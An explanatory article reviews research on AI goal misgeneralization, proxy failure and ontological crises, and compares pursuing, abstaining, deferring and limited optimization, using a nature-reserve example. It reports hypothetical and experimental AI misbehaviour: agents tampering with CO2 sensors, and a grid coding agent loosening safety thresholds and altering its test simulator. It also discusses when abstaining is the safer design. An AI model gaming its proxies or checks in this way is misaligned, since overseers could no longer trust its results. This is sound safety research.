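# Abstention, deferral and limited optimization when an AI agent's goal no longer applies

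## How a goal can stop applying in a new situation

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, which is its goal. People give an agent a goal by writing a rule, supplying a score for it to raise, or showing it examples and leaving it to find the pattern. In each case they have familiar conditions in mind. A goal such as "collect the coin", "protect native species" or "avoid harm" depends on *goal concepts* (coin, native species, harm), and only a finite set of past cases determined how the agent applies them.

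When an agent goes into use, it meets situations that differ from those it trained on. Machine-learning researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*, and they describe a situation beyond the training range as *out of distribution*. Most shifts do no harm. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. A shift causes problems when it affects a concept used to define the agent's goal.

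Suppose an automated manager runs a nature reserve and has been told to protect native species. For years it has guarded the nests of a native bird and trapped an introduced relative. One spring its cameras pick up hybrids of the two. Should it guard their nests, trap them, leave them alone or call a warden? The answer depends partly on what has gone wrong. The manager's past decisions may fit more than one meaning of "native". It may be using a score based on bird counts that are no longer meaningful. Or there may be no settled meaning of "native", for the manager or anyone else, that covers hybrids.

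### Several readings fit the same past

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions. Nobody writes a goal into the program, so observers infer one from what the policy does. A *reading* is a candidate goal that fits everything the agent was told or trained on. Training rewards behaviour, so it cannot separate readings that call for the same behaviour.

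*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) is the standard demonstration. The researchers trained neural networks to play CoinRun, an arcade-style game with computer-generated levels. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only thing that scores. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with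 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can collect the coin without pursuing it because the coin often lies on the way.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned identical rewards in every training level, so both goals are consistent with the training. In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, a choice that might make a human hesitate too. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is wrong depends on whether the designers cared about yellow things or about lines, and the training gave no evidence either way.

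In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that the reading of a goal that a network learns depends on its inductive bias (its built-in preference for some patterns over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. In one of their cases, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was accumulating. By skilfully pursuing the wrong reading, it did worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

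In the games, a scoring rule existed but the agent failed to learn it. Everyday tasks often have no such rule. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the hypothetical example of a robot that learned to make coffee on worktops holding only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put to use, it finds a vase on the worktop. Everything in its training is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral.

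### Why more training data does not settle the matter

Training on more situations works when designers know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues report something similar from a game in which apples score points and shields protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, kept hoarding shields after they had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and they switched to collecting apples. The short-episode agents hoarded shields even though they had never received a reward for picking one up, so their training did contain the information that shields were only a means.

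*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can fail to rule out a wrong reading of the goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the right one. Call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect under the wrong reading can fall more than some amount *C* short under the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the levels in use. A policy that follows the wrong reading everywhere loses nothing on the other training levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it accepts any policy within ε of it. If α is no greater than ε, training can accept the wrong policy, which can then fall more than β*C*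 short of the best possible score in use. For example, a tolerance of 1% is too loose to rule out the wrong policy if only one training level in a thousand is distinguishing. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and in CoinRun, two distinguishing levels in a hundred already helped a great deal.

Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short, which brings rare levels into training. This assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. In the vase example, neither assumption holds until somebody thinks of vases. Designers can add vases, as Plaut says, but they cannot add everything, and situations will keep arising that were not possible at the time of training.

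Other missing cases can't be supplied because nobody can label them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the verdicts equally well. The two goals give different answers only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. More verdicts of the same quality won't distinguish the goals, because the engineer gets those cases wrong.

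Friedl and colleagues also state the problem in general terms. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both make exactly the same policies optimal under every condition available in training. If the two goals diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The assumption of indifference is the weak point of this result, since real training methods are biased towards some agents over others. But that bias helps only if it favours the intended goal, and in CoinRun it favoured reaching the wall.

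Language-model developers have tried to improve how models handle new situations by adding a stage called alignment midtraining before the fine-tuning that shapes their behaviour. This stage is meant to instil beliefs and motives that influence what a model learns from the fine-tuning examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested whether this makes up for gaps in those examples. Midtraining improved behaviour in cases the fine-tuning had left out, but it lost effectiveness when training only described a behaviour and neither stage contained a direct example of it. The study concludes that midtraining is not a comprehensive fix.

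### The score goes on returning numbers

Designers usually give an agent a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. Because the score is a function, it returns a number in any situation, including those where it no longer tracks the goal, and no one can tell from the number alone that this has happened.

The CoinRun agent contained a learned score of this kind. Its training method pairs the policy with a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic's estimate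 tracked the wall, while the policy moved right regardless. Inspecting the critic to find the agent's goal would therefore have given a wrong answer, and a different one from the wrong answer the agent's behaviour suggested.

In this example the mistake arose in learning, but designers can also build it in. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that is meant to cut carbon emissions and is scored by a network of CO2 sensors. The score reflects the state of the air as long as the agent leaves the sensors alone. Once the agent can interfere with them, the best score no longer corresponds to the cleanest air. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Franklin and colleagues explain that selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for the real goal and partly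 for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The agent's own search can therefore take it out of distribution, and a more thorough search takes it further.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly chosen reward. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores well on it while doing what nobody wanted, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores badly. This matters in practice because a designer who only watches the reward would catch the CoinRun agent and miss the one with the sensors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur together, when people specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes it badly.

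In the reserve, the proxy might be the number of birds that the cameras classify as native. If the hybrids look enough like native birds to be counted, that number can rise while the unmixed birds die out.

### The concept has no settled application

In the cases so far, the agent missed a right answer, but there may not always be one. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That was easy to check and coincided with everything else they meant by death, including permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a police AI using the old definition would arrest them. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, has long studied this problem under the name *model splintering*. On this account, most human concepts stand for sets of features that happen to occur together, and a concept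 splinters when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits.

Splintering can happen without a change in the world. In an example from Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI earns reward whenever people click a button to say that they are happy with an interaction. Later it starts to register smiles too, and finds that smiles and clicks match almost perfectly in its old data, so the reward could have been meant to track either one. This ambiguity is harmless until the AI meets smiling people who leave without clicking and bored people who click at random. Part of the change was in the AI's picture of the world, which had gained smiles as a feature. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places all such cases on one continuum, with the repainted car at one end and a wholesale change of ontology (the agent's inventory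 of what exists) at the other.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already worked on that far end. An agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a given temperature, which its designers spelled out in terms of moving atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not figure in its model at all. The goal refers to nothing in the new model, and the agent cannot plan until it has translated it. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. One escape is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which survive any change of theory. De Blanc rejects it, because an input is only a proxy for what the designers want in the world and the agent may manipulate it.

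De Blanc proposes a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the expected value of *U* under the distribution that φ assigns to it. The method chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then learns that there are five. The method mapped each end cell to the matching old end cell, and the middle cell to the two old inner cells with about equal probability, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

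That is the intuitive answer, but the corridor is an easy case. The agent can see when it is at an end, so the only concept its goal needs is tied to something both models share. Even so, de Blanc allows that one step short of the end is a conceivable answer, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that a concept carries over safely. Roughly, the concept must account for all the interaction between certain parts of the world, and each of those parts must carry enough information to recover it. The temperature of a gas at rest comes close to meeting these conditions. A thermometer in any corner can measure it, and once it is known, examining one corner reveals little more about another. But an old concept can correspond to more than one new one. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong traces the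 old idea that it is hot today to two modern concepts, the physicist's quantity and the felt sensation. Physics doesn't determine which of the two a heating system should use.

The hybrid birds may be like this. The manager could know each bird's full ancestry and still not know whether to call it native, because that depends on what the people who gave the instruction would count as native. If they had an unwritten rule in mind, or would all arrive at the same rule after thinking it over, the manager is merely uncertain and can ask them. But they might say "protect" if somebody described the birds as the last carriers of native genes, and "trap" if somebody described them as the first wave of an invasion. In that case, it is meaningless to assign a probability of 0.6 to hybrids being native, because there is no settled answer to be uncertain about. Asking does not help much either, since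 a manager that can foresee the effect of its wording determines the answer by how it words the question.

Armstrong thinks such cases are real. In the AXRP interview, he denies that there is any "true essence of human value" to aim at, and *Reward splintering for AI design* accepts that at some point several extensions of a value remain possible and there is nothing further to learn. His remedy is to extend the concept while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Someone who believes that every moral question has a correct answer will disagree, and will see the hybrids as just another case, though a hard one, of choosing between competing readings. The formal results do not settle this disagreement. Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and agent share the same set of variables, and leave open what an honest answer would be when a question corresponds to nothing in the agent's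 world model.

### The choice, stated formally

Let *R* be the set of readings. Each reading *r* assigns a value *r*(*s*, *a*) to taking action *a* in situation *s*. In every past situation, the same actions were best on all readings in *R*. In the present situation *x*, no action is best on all of them. This excludes cases where the readings differ in ways that don't affect which action to choose. For example, if they differ only on whether the vase is worth something or nothing, and the robot can reach round it just as easily, the robot doesn't need to find out which reading is right.

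| Response | What the agent does in *x* | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue | Takes the best action under the likeliest reading, or the action with the highest average of *r*(*x*, *a*), weighted by the probability of each reading | Probabilities over *R* |
| Abstain | Declines to act on the goal and takes a fallback, such as stopping or handing back control | A sign that the goal has failed, and a fallback that is tolerable |
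| Defer | Passes the decision to a mentor, a person or system it can ask | A sign that the goal has failed, a competent mentor, and time |
| Guard against the worst | Takes the action whose lowest value across *R* is highest | The set *R*, without probabilities |
| Optimize less | Keeps its score but stops short of the highest-scoring action, for instance by staying near what trusted people do | A trusted pattern of behaviour |

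Averaging across readings and comparing their lowest values both assume a common scale, on which one unit of value under "native means unmixed" equals one unit under "native means descended from the birds that were here". The training data doesn't provide that scale.

The suitable responses depend on the kind of failure. When a goal has rival readings, all five responses are open if the agent has noticed them. When a concept is unsettled, the agent may still have *R* but no basis for assigning probabilities over it, which favours the worst-case rule over averaging. The hardest case is a proxy that no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, because the agent has a single score, sees no disagreement, and has nothing to prompt it to abstain or ask. Optimizing less requires a record of trusted behaviour relevant to the case, but not a list of readings or a sign that something is wrong. For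 a bird that no warden has met before, there may be little relevant behaviour on record.

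## The case for pursuing a best guess at the goal

An agent that doubts its goal can treat the doubt like any other uncertainty. A doctor who cannot tell which of two illnesses a patient has must still choose a treatment, and does so by considering how likely each illness is and what each treatment would do in either case. On the expected-value view, an agent should weigh the possible interpretations of its goal in the same way.

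### Weighing the readings

Let *p*(*r*) be the probability that reading *r* is the right one, given everything the agent knows. The expected value of taking action *a* in situation *x* is

EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*r*) · *r*(*x*, *a*),

where the sum runs over every reading in *R*. The agent takes the action with the highest total. In the nature reserve, suppose that the right intervention is worth 10 and the wrong one costs 20:

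| Action | Value if hybrids count as native (probability 0.6) | Value if they do not (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the nests | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Trap the birds | −20 | 10 | −8 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager adopted the likelier reading, it would guard the nests. Weighting the outcomes by probability leads it to leave the birds alone instead, because guarding them by mistake would lose twice what guarding them correctly would gain. Guarding is the better choice only if the probability that hybrids count as native exceeds two thirds. An expected-value agent can therefore be cautious without a separate rule requiring caution. It can also act when inaction would be worse. Suppose a flood will destroy the nests unless the manager acts, and losing a native brood counts as −15. Leaving the birds alone now has an expected value of −9, so guarding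 them, at −2, becomes the best of the three options. A rule of doing nothing whenever the goal is in doubt would leave the birds alone even then.

Asking enters the calculation as one more action. A warden who always knew the right answer would let the manager collect 10 whichever way the answer fell, instead of the 0 it gets by leaving the birds alone, so the call is worth making at any price below 10. A warden who is right 80% of the time is worth less: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. In general, if *y* is the answer the agent will receive, the value of the information is

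VOI = E[max EV(*a* | *y*)] − max EV(*a*),

the expected value of choosing after the answer minus that of choosing now. This is never negative for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The agent should ask when VOI exceeds the price, which includes whatever goes wrong while it waits for a reply. Waiting works the same way, with *y* standing for what time will reveal, such as whether the hybrids can breed. An advocate of the view can therefore accept most sensible cases of abstaining or deferring, and can also explain what makes them sensible.

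The calculation requires two inputs that are not in the training data, and one of them is the probability of each reading. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two readings only if it is more likely under one than the other. Rival readings fit the training data equally well, so training leaves the odds between them unchanged. The 0.6 must come from another source, such as knowledge of how people use the word "native" or a preference for simpler goals.

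The other input is a common scale across readings. The philosopher Sven Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all its values by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how it ranks gambles. This freedom is harmless within one reading, but it can change the decision in a weighted sum. If the manager halves every value in the column for "they do not count", that reading still recommends the same action, yet the expected value of guarding rises from −2 to 2 and guarding beats leaving the birds alone. Someone has to make a value judgement about how much a mistake under one meaning of "native" matters compared with a mistake under the other.

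### Extending a concept beyond its examples

Armstrong argues that an agent must sometimes guess, because its training data is always insufficient. Some designers would prefer an agent that acts only where its examples settle the matter, but he argues that such an agent would hardly ever act, since every new situation differs from the examples in some respect. The skill an agent needs, which he calls *concept extrapolation*, is taking a concept or goal defined in a narrow training situation and carrying it safely into a more general one, perhaps one so extreme that the original concept barely makes sense there. People have some of this skill, but Armstrong thinks an aligned AI would need more.

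A natural way to do this safely is in small steps. The agent extends the concept only to cases it is sure of, adds those cases to its examples, and repeats. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), examines where this would lead. It imagines a vault that holds a diamond, an AI that predicts what the vault's cameras will record, and a second program, the reporter, which inspects the first one's internal computations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can label only an easy set of cases. The essay sets two requirements for any method of finding a reporter:

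- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Together these imply that the extra "yes" is correct, so researchers can add it to the easy set and run the method again on the larger set. If they can always find a predictor whose computations contain what the next step needs, they can repeat the process until it covers every case.

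The essay treats this conclusion as absurd. In one of its examples, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, until a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have extended the distinction in several ways, and they chose among them according to their own purposes. A method that settled every such case would need to know people's purposes, but its data would consist only of factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where that knowledge would come from. The essay suggests, without formal proof, that no method can meet both requirements.

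Readers who commented on the essay challenged its assumptions. One argued that the puzzle arises only because the method gives its own guesses as much confidence as the original labels, and that it would disappear if confidence fell with each step away from the examples. Another calculated the effect of a small error rate. Twenty on/off switches have about a million possible states. If half of them are safe, and the method adds them one at a time with one error in 1,024, the chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10²²³. A third pointed out that two worlds can agree on every easy case and differ on a harder one. In that case, a reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" has to say "no" to the harder one in both worlds. The reply was that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning. Labelled examples of cats and dogs also fit some stranger distinction, yet classifiers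 usually learn the intended one.

These objections weaken the version of gradual extension that claims certainty. The expected-value view needs only the version in which confidence declines, since an agent whose confidence has declined far enough will have more to gain than lose by asking. But the agent still has to know how fast its confidence should fall. An example given in the comments in defense of the essay is a surgical robot whose plan would leave a pet dog healthy but mirror-imaged down to its molecules. The dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth, while a mirror-imaged diamond would be fine. The change matters only for the dog because people value different things about dogs and diamonds. The essay concludes that even knowing when to stop extending a concept requires understanding human values. If so, abstaining does not avoid the problem, because an agent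 that abstains on unfamiliar cases must also decide which differences make a case unfamiliar.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even with the right readings and the right probabilities, an agent can only estimate what each action would achieve. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in 2006 that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when no single estimate is biased, an effect they called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose that every option is worth exactly 0, and that the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Considering more options therefore raises the winner's estimated value, while its true value stays at 0.

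*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect is general. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is best, and a true value no higher. The agent therefore overestimates the apparent best option by at least as much as it overestimates the true best option, and its error on the true best option averages zero.

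The ten worthless options are an extreme case, because differences in true value make the curse milder. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article gives an average disappointment of 0.54 for three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, replacing a figure of 0.22 that came from a faulty simulation. The agent picks the best of these options 73% of the time. When the gaps between the values widen to 2, the average disappointment falls to 0.21. Shared errors also help, because if the manager miscounts the birds and so overestimates every plan by the same amount, the error doesn't favor any plan over the others.

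When every estimate is equally reliable and the options are otherwise alike, the optimizer's curse makes the agent expect too much of the option with the highest estimate, but that option is still the best choice. The curse does harm when the agent compares that option with one whose value it knows better, such as a safe fallback. Suppose an agent with ten worthless plans could instead stop and collect a guaranteed payoff of 1. At least one of the ten estimates will exceed 1 about 82% of the time, and each time the agent will give up the 1 for nothing.

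A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, found that when the reliability of estimates varies enough between options, the option with the highest estimate is predictably the wrong choice. This applies to an agent outside its training range, because the actions it knows least about have the noisiest estimates and so are the most likely to rank first by luck.

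Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a view of how much such options are usually worth. If true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and an estimate *v* has standard error σ, the corrected value is

*m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (*v* − *m*).

This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate towards the mean, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. If *m* = 0, τ = 1 and all ten estimates have a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 2.18. Shrinkage reduces this to 1.09, which is that option's true value on average. The correction removes the disappointment because corrected values are right on average given all the estimates, whichever option the agent picks after seeing them.

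Shrinkage can also change which option the agent chooses. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated value of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar plan has an estimated value of 2 with a standard error of 2. Shrinkage lowers these estimates to 0.8 and 0.4, so maximizing expected value leads the agent to take the familiar plan, without a separate rule requiring caution.

The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is knowing where to get the probabilities. One possible source is the options themselves. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls publishing much the same solution a year after Smith and Winkler. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which infers the prior from a whole family of similar cases. If ten estimates differ no more than expected from their standard errors, the true values probably differ little, and the method shrinks the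 estimates heavily toward their average.

This works as long as the new option belongs to the family. Suppose the ten options are worthless but the agent's prior, learned in a more varied setting, has τ = 3. The agent then keeps 90% of each estimate, the best option looks worth about 1.38, and the agent still gives up the certain 1 about 76% of the time. A wrong standard error has a similar effect. If the agent believes its estimate for the unfamiliar plan is as precise as the one for the familiar plan, it shrinks the 2 only to 1.6 and chooses the unfamiliar plan after all. An agent that learned how accurate its estimates are in familiar conditions is liable to make this error when conditions change. An overly sceptical prior, by contrast, leads the agent to pass over good options.

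### When the goal leaves something out

Shrinkage deals with random error, but not with considerations that the agent's score omits. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled such omissions in a 2020 paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which Neth restates and criticizes. In their model, a state of the world is a list of *n* features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function limits which states the agent can reach. True utility, the proxy and the cost all vary continuously. True utility and cost rise with every feature, and the proxy rises with every feature it includes.

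Their basic theorem is that as the agent approaches the highest possible proxy score, it drives every feature the proxy omits down to its minimum. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy score and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. The score would rise, so the agent had not yet reached the maximum.

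Neth gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, both features have a minimum of 0, and the agent can reach any state where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If both features started at 3, this agent has reduced true utility from 6 to about 4.25.

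To show how far true utility can fall, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, gains in one feature cannot make up for ever greater losses in another. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of utility, however low, there is an omitted feature such that true utility will eventually fall to that level or below and stay there if the feature's minimum is low enough.

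Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because whether maximizing the proxy does harm depends on how low the minimum is. If the world in the example starts with both features at 2, maximizing happiness alone raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, even though Compactness holds. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can plainly fail in a world with such a limit. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now and that every reachable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. The basic theorem then implies that maximizing the proxy ends up worse than leaving the world as it is. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and it seems plausible wherever an omitted feature matters a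 lot. But the result concerns only where maximization ends. Neth allows that a proxy may do good for a while, and the model doesn't determine how long.

Averaging over readings is a partial answer, because the theorem applies only to features that no reading counts. Suppose that Neth's agent gives a probability of 0.9 to "only happiness matters" and 0.1 to "happiness and beauty matter equally", and puts both readings on the same scale. It then maximizes *x* + 0.1*y* and ends with a true utility of 5.05, which is better than 4.25 but still below the starting point of 6. If it gives each reading a probability of 0.5, it ends with 6.47. How much averaging helps therefore depends on the probability given to readings that include the missing feature. Averaging doesn't protect a feature that nobody thought to include, such as the vase on the worktop.

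### When competence makes the outcome worse

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed goal safe. The goal in their model is a reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent knows its environment, receives a proxy for the true reward, and picks the policy that maximizes the proxy. They measure its performance against two baselines:

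- The *contemporary value*, *V*₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A neural network with random settings is a typical policy of this kind. A robot controlled by one would fall over and lie there.
- The *primordial value*, *V̄*, is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximizes a reward function that carries no information about the environment or what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

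Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings in which *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† that lies between *V̄* + σ̄/2 and *V*₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline.

Their main theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the environment makes possible, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under those conditions, a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must carry at least

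(1 / *p*) · *D*(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome: the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. If the proxy carries less information than this, maximizing it is catastrophic. As Marklund and colleagues interpret the formula, *D* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/*p* is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list so that at least one of them turns out to be possible.

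Whether developers can meet the requirement depends on the values involved. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for *V̄* + σ̄/2 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. In their example, a coding agent's outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. *D* itself would reach that size only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of a trillion.

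This result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people can describe large classes of acceptable outcomes in a sentence. Marklund and colleagues address this by letting outcomes fall into known groups that share a reward. The bound then depends on how attainable a group is, and they argue that a group will be about as hard to attain as a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is reasonable for small groups of near-identical outcomes, but much less so for a group as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which some policy can almost always achieve. If an agent can learn the value of such broad groups, the requirement may be modest.

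The theorem also covers only a reward that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. It does not cover an agent that keeps asking people and revising its probabilities, and Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as a possible remedy. Their result therefore counts against calculating the weighted sum once and maximizing it from then on. It does not refute the full expected-value view, in which the agent can ask at any point, but it does make asking too little a more serious mistake.

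Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can still be useful to a restrained agent. Their agent starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies and may depart from it to gain proxy reward, with a penalty that grows with the distance. A number λ sets the weight of proxy reward relative to this penalty. However few bits the designer may send, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true reward above *V*₀, unless the best uninformed policies are certain to be equally good in practice. They name this *Goldilocks' Law*. It shows that a suitable proxy and degree of restraint exist, but not how to find them. Quantilizers, described in a later section, are one attempt to set the degree of restraint.

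This argument relies on uninformed behaviour being fairly safe. If *V*₀ were no higher than *V̄* + σ̄/2, no threshold would fit between the baselines, and the theorem would not apply. Marklund and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, people go on running the grid as before. If it acts at random, it is unlikely to write a change that anyone would accept. A competent agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous. If it were scored on the number of outages, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. Shah and colleagues' sphere game is a small-scale example of this pattern, since the agent that skilfully followed the wrong bot scored worse than one that moved at random.

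But the grid is safe from a random agent because people already run it and review the agent's code before using it. If the agent controlled the switches directly, its random commands could black out a city. Other systems need continual, informed control to stay as they are. An aircraft on autopilot will crash if its controls move at random, and an introduced species will spread through a reserve if the manager stops trapping. Where people have already handed such a system to an agent, an uninformed policy may do as much damage as a competent agent with the wrong goal.

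## The case for declining to act

An agent can decline to act only if the result of doing nothing is tolerable. A program that reads handwritten forms can leave an illegible word for a clerk, and the reserve manager can leave the hybrids alone for a season. Researchers have proved many results about when to use such a fallback. Most of these results concern classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to cases, so they must be adapted somewhat before they apply to goals.

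### Chow's rule

Suppose a program labels photographs of birds "native" or "introduced". A correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and leaving the photograph to a person has a loss of *d*. If the likelier label has probability *p*, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the program should abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, that is, when *p* is below 1 − *d*. This is Chow's rule, which goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970).

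With an abstention penalty of *d* = 0.2, the program labels a photograph only if the more likely label has a probability of at least 0.8. If that probability is 0.9, the expected loss from answering is 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so the program answers. If it is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4, so the program abstains. If *d* were 0.5 or more, the program would never abstain, because the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5.

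Take 100 photographs, of which 50 have a top probability of 0.99, 30 have 0.9 and 20 have 0.6:

| Abstain when top probability is below | Coverage | Expected wrong labels | Error rate among labelled photographs | Total cost at *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 100% | 11.5 | 11.5% | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.5 | 4.4% | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% | 10.5 |

A stricter threshold always lowers the number of errors here, but past 0.8 the extra abstentions do more harm than the errors they prevent. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. When the threshold rises past a value *t*, the program would have mislabelled each newly excluded photograph with probability 1 − *t*. Adding up these avoided errors gives the error rate at every threshold, without anyone checking a label.

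*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

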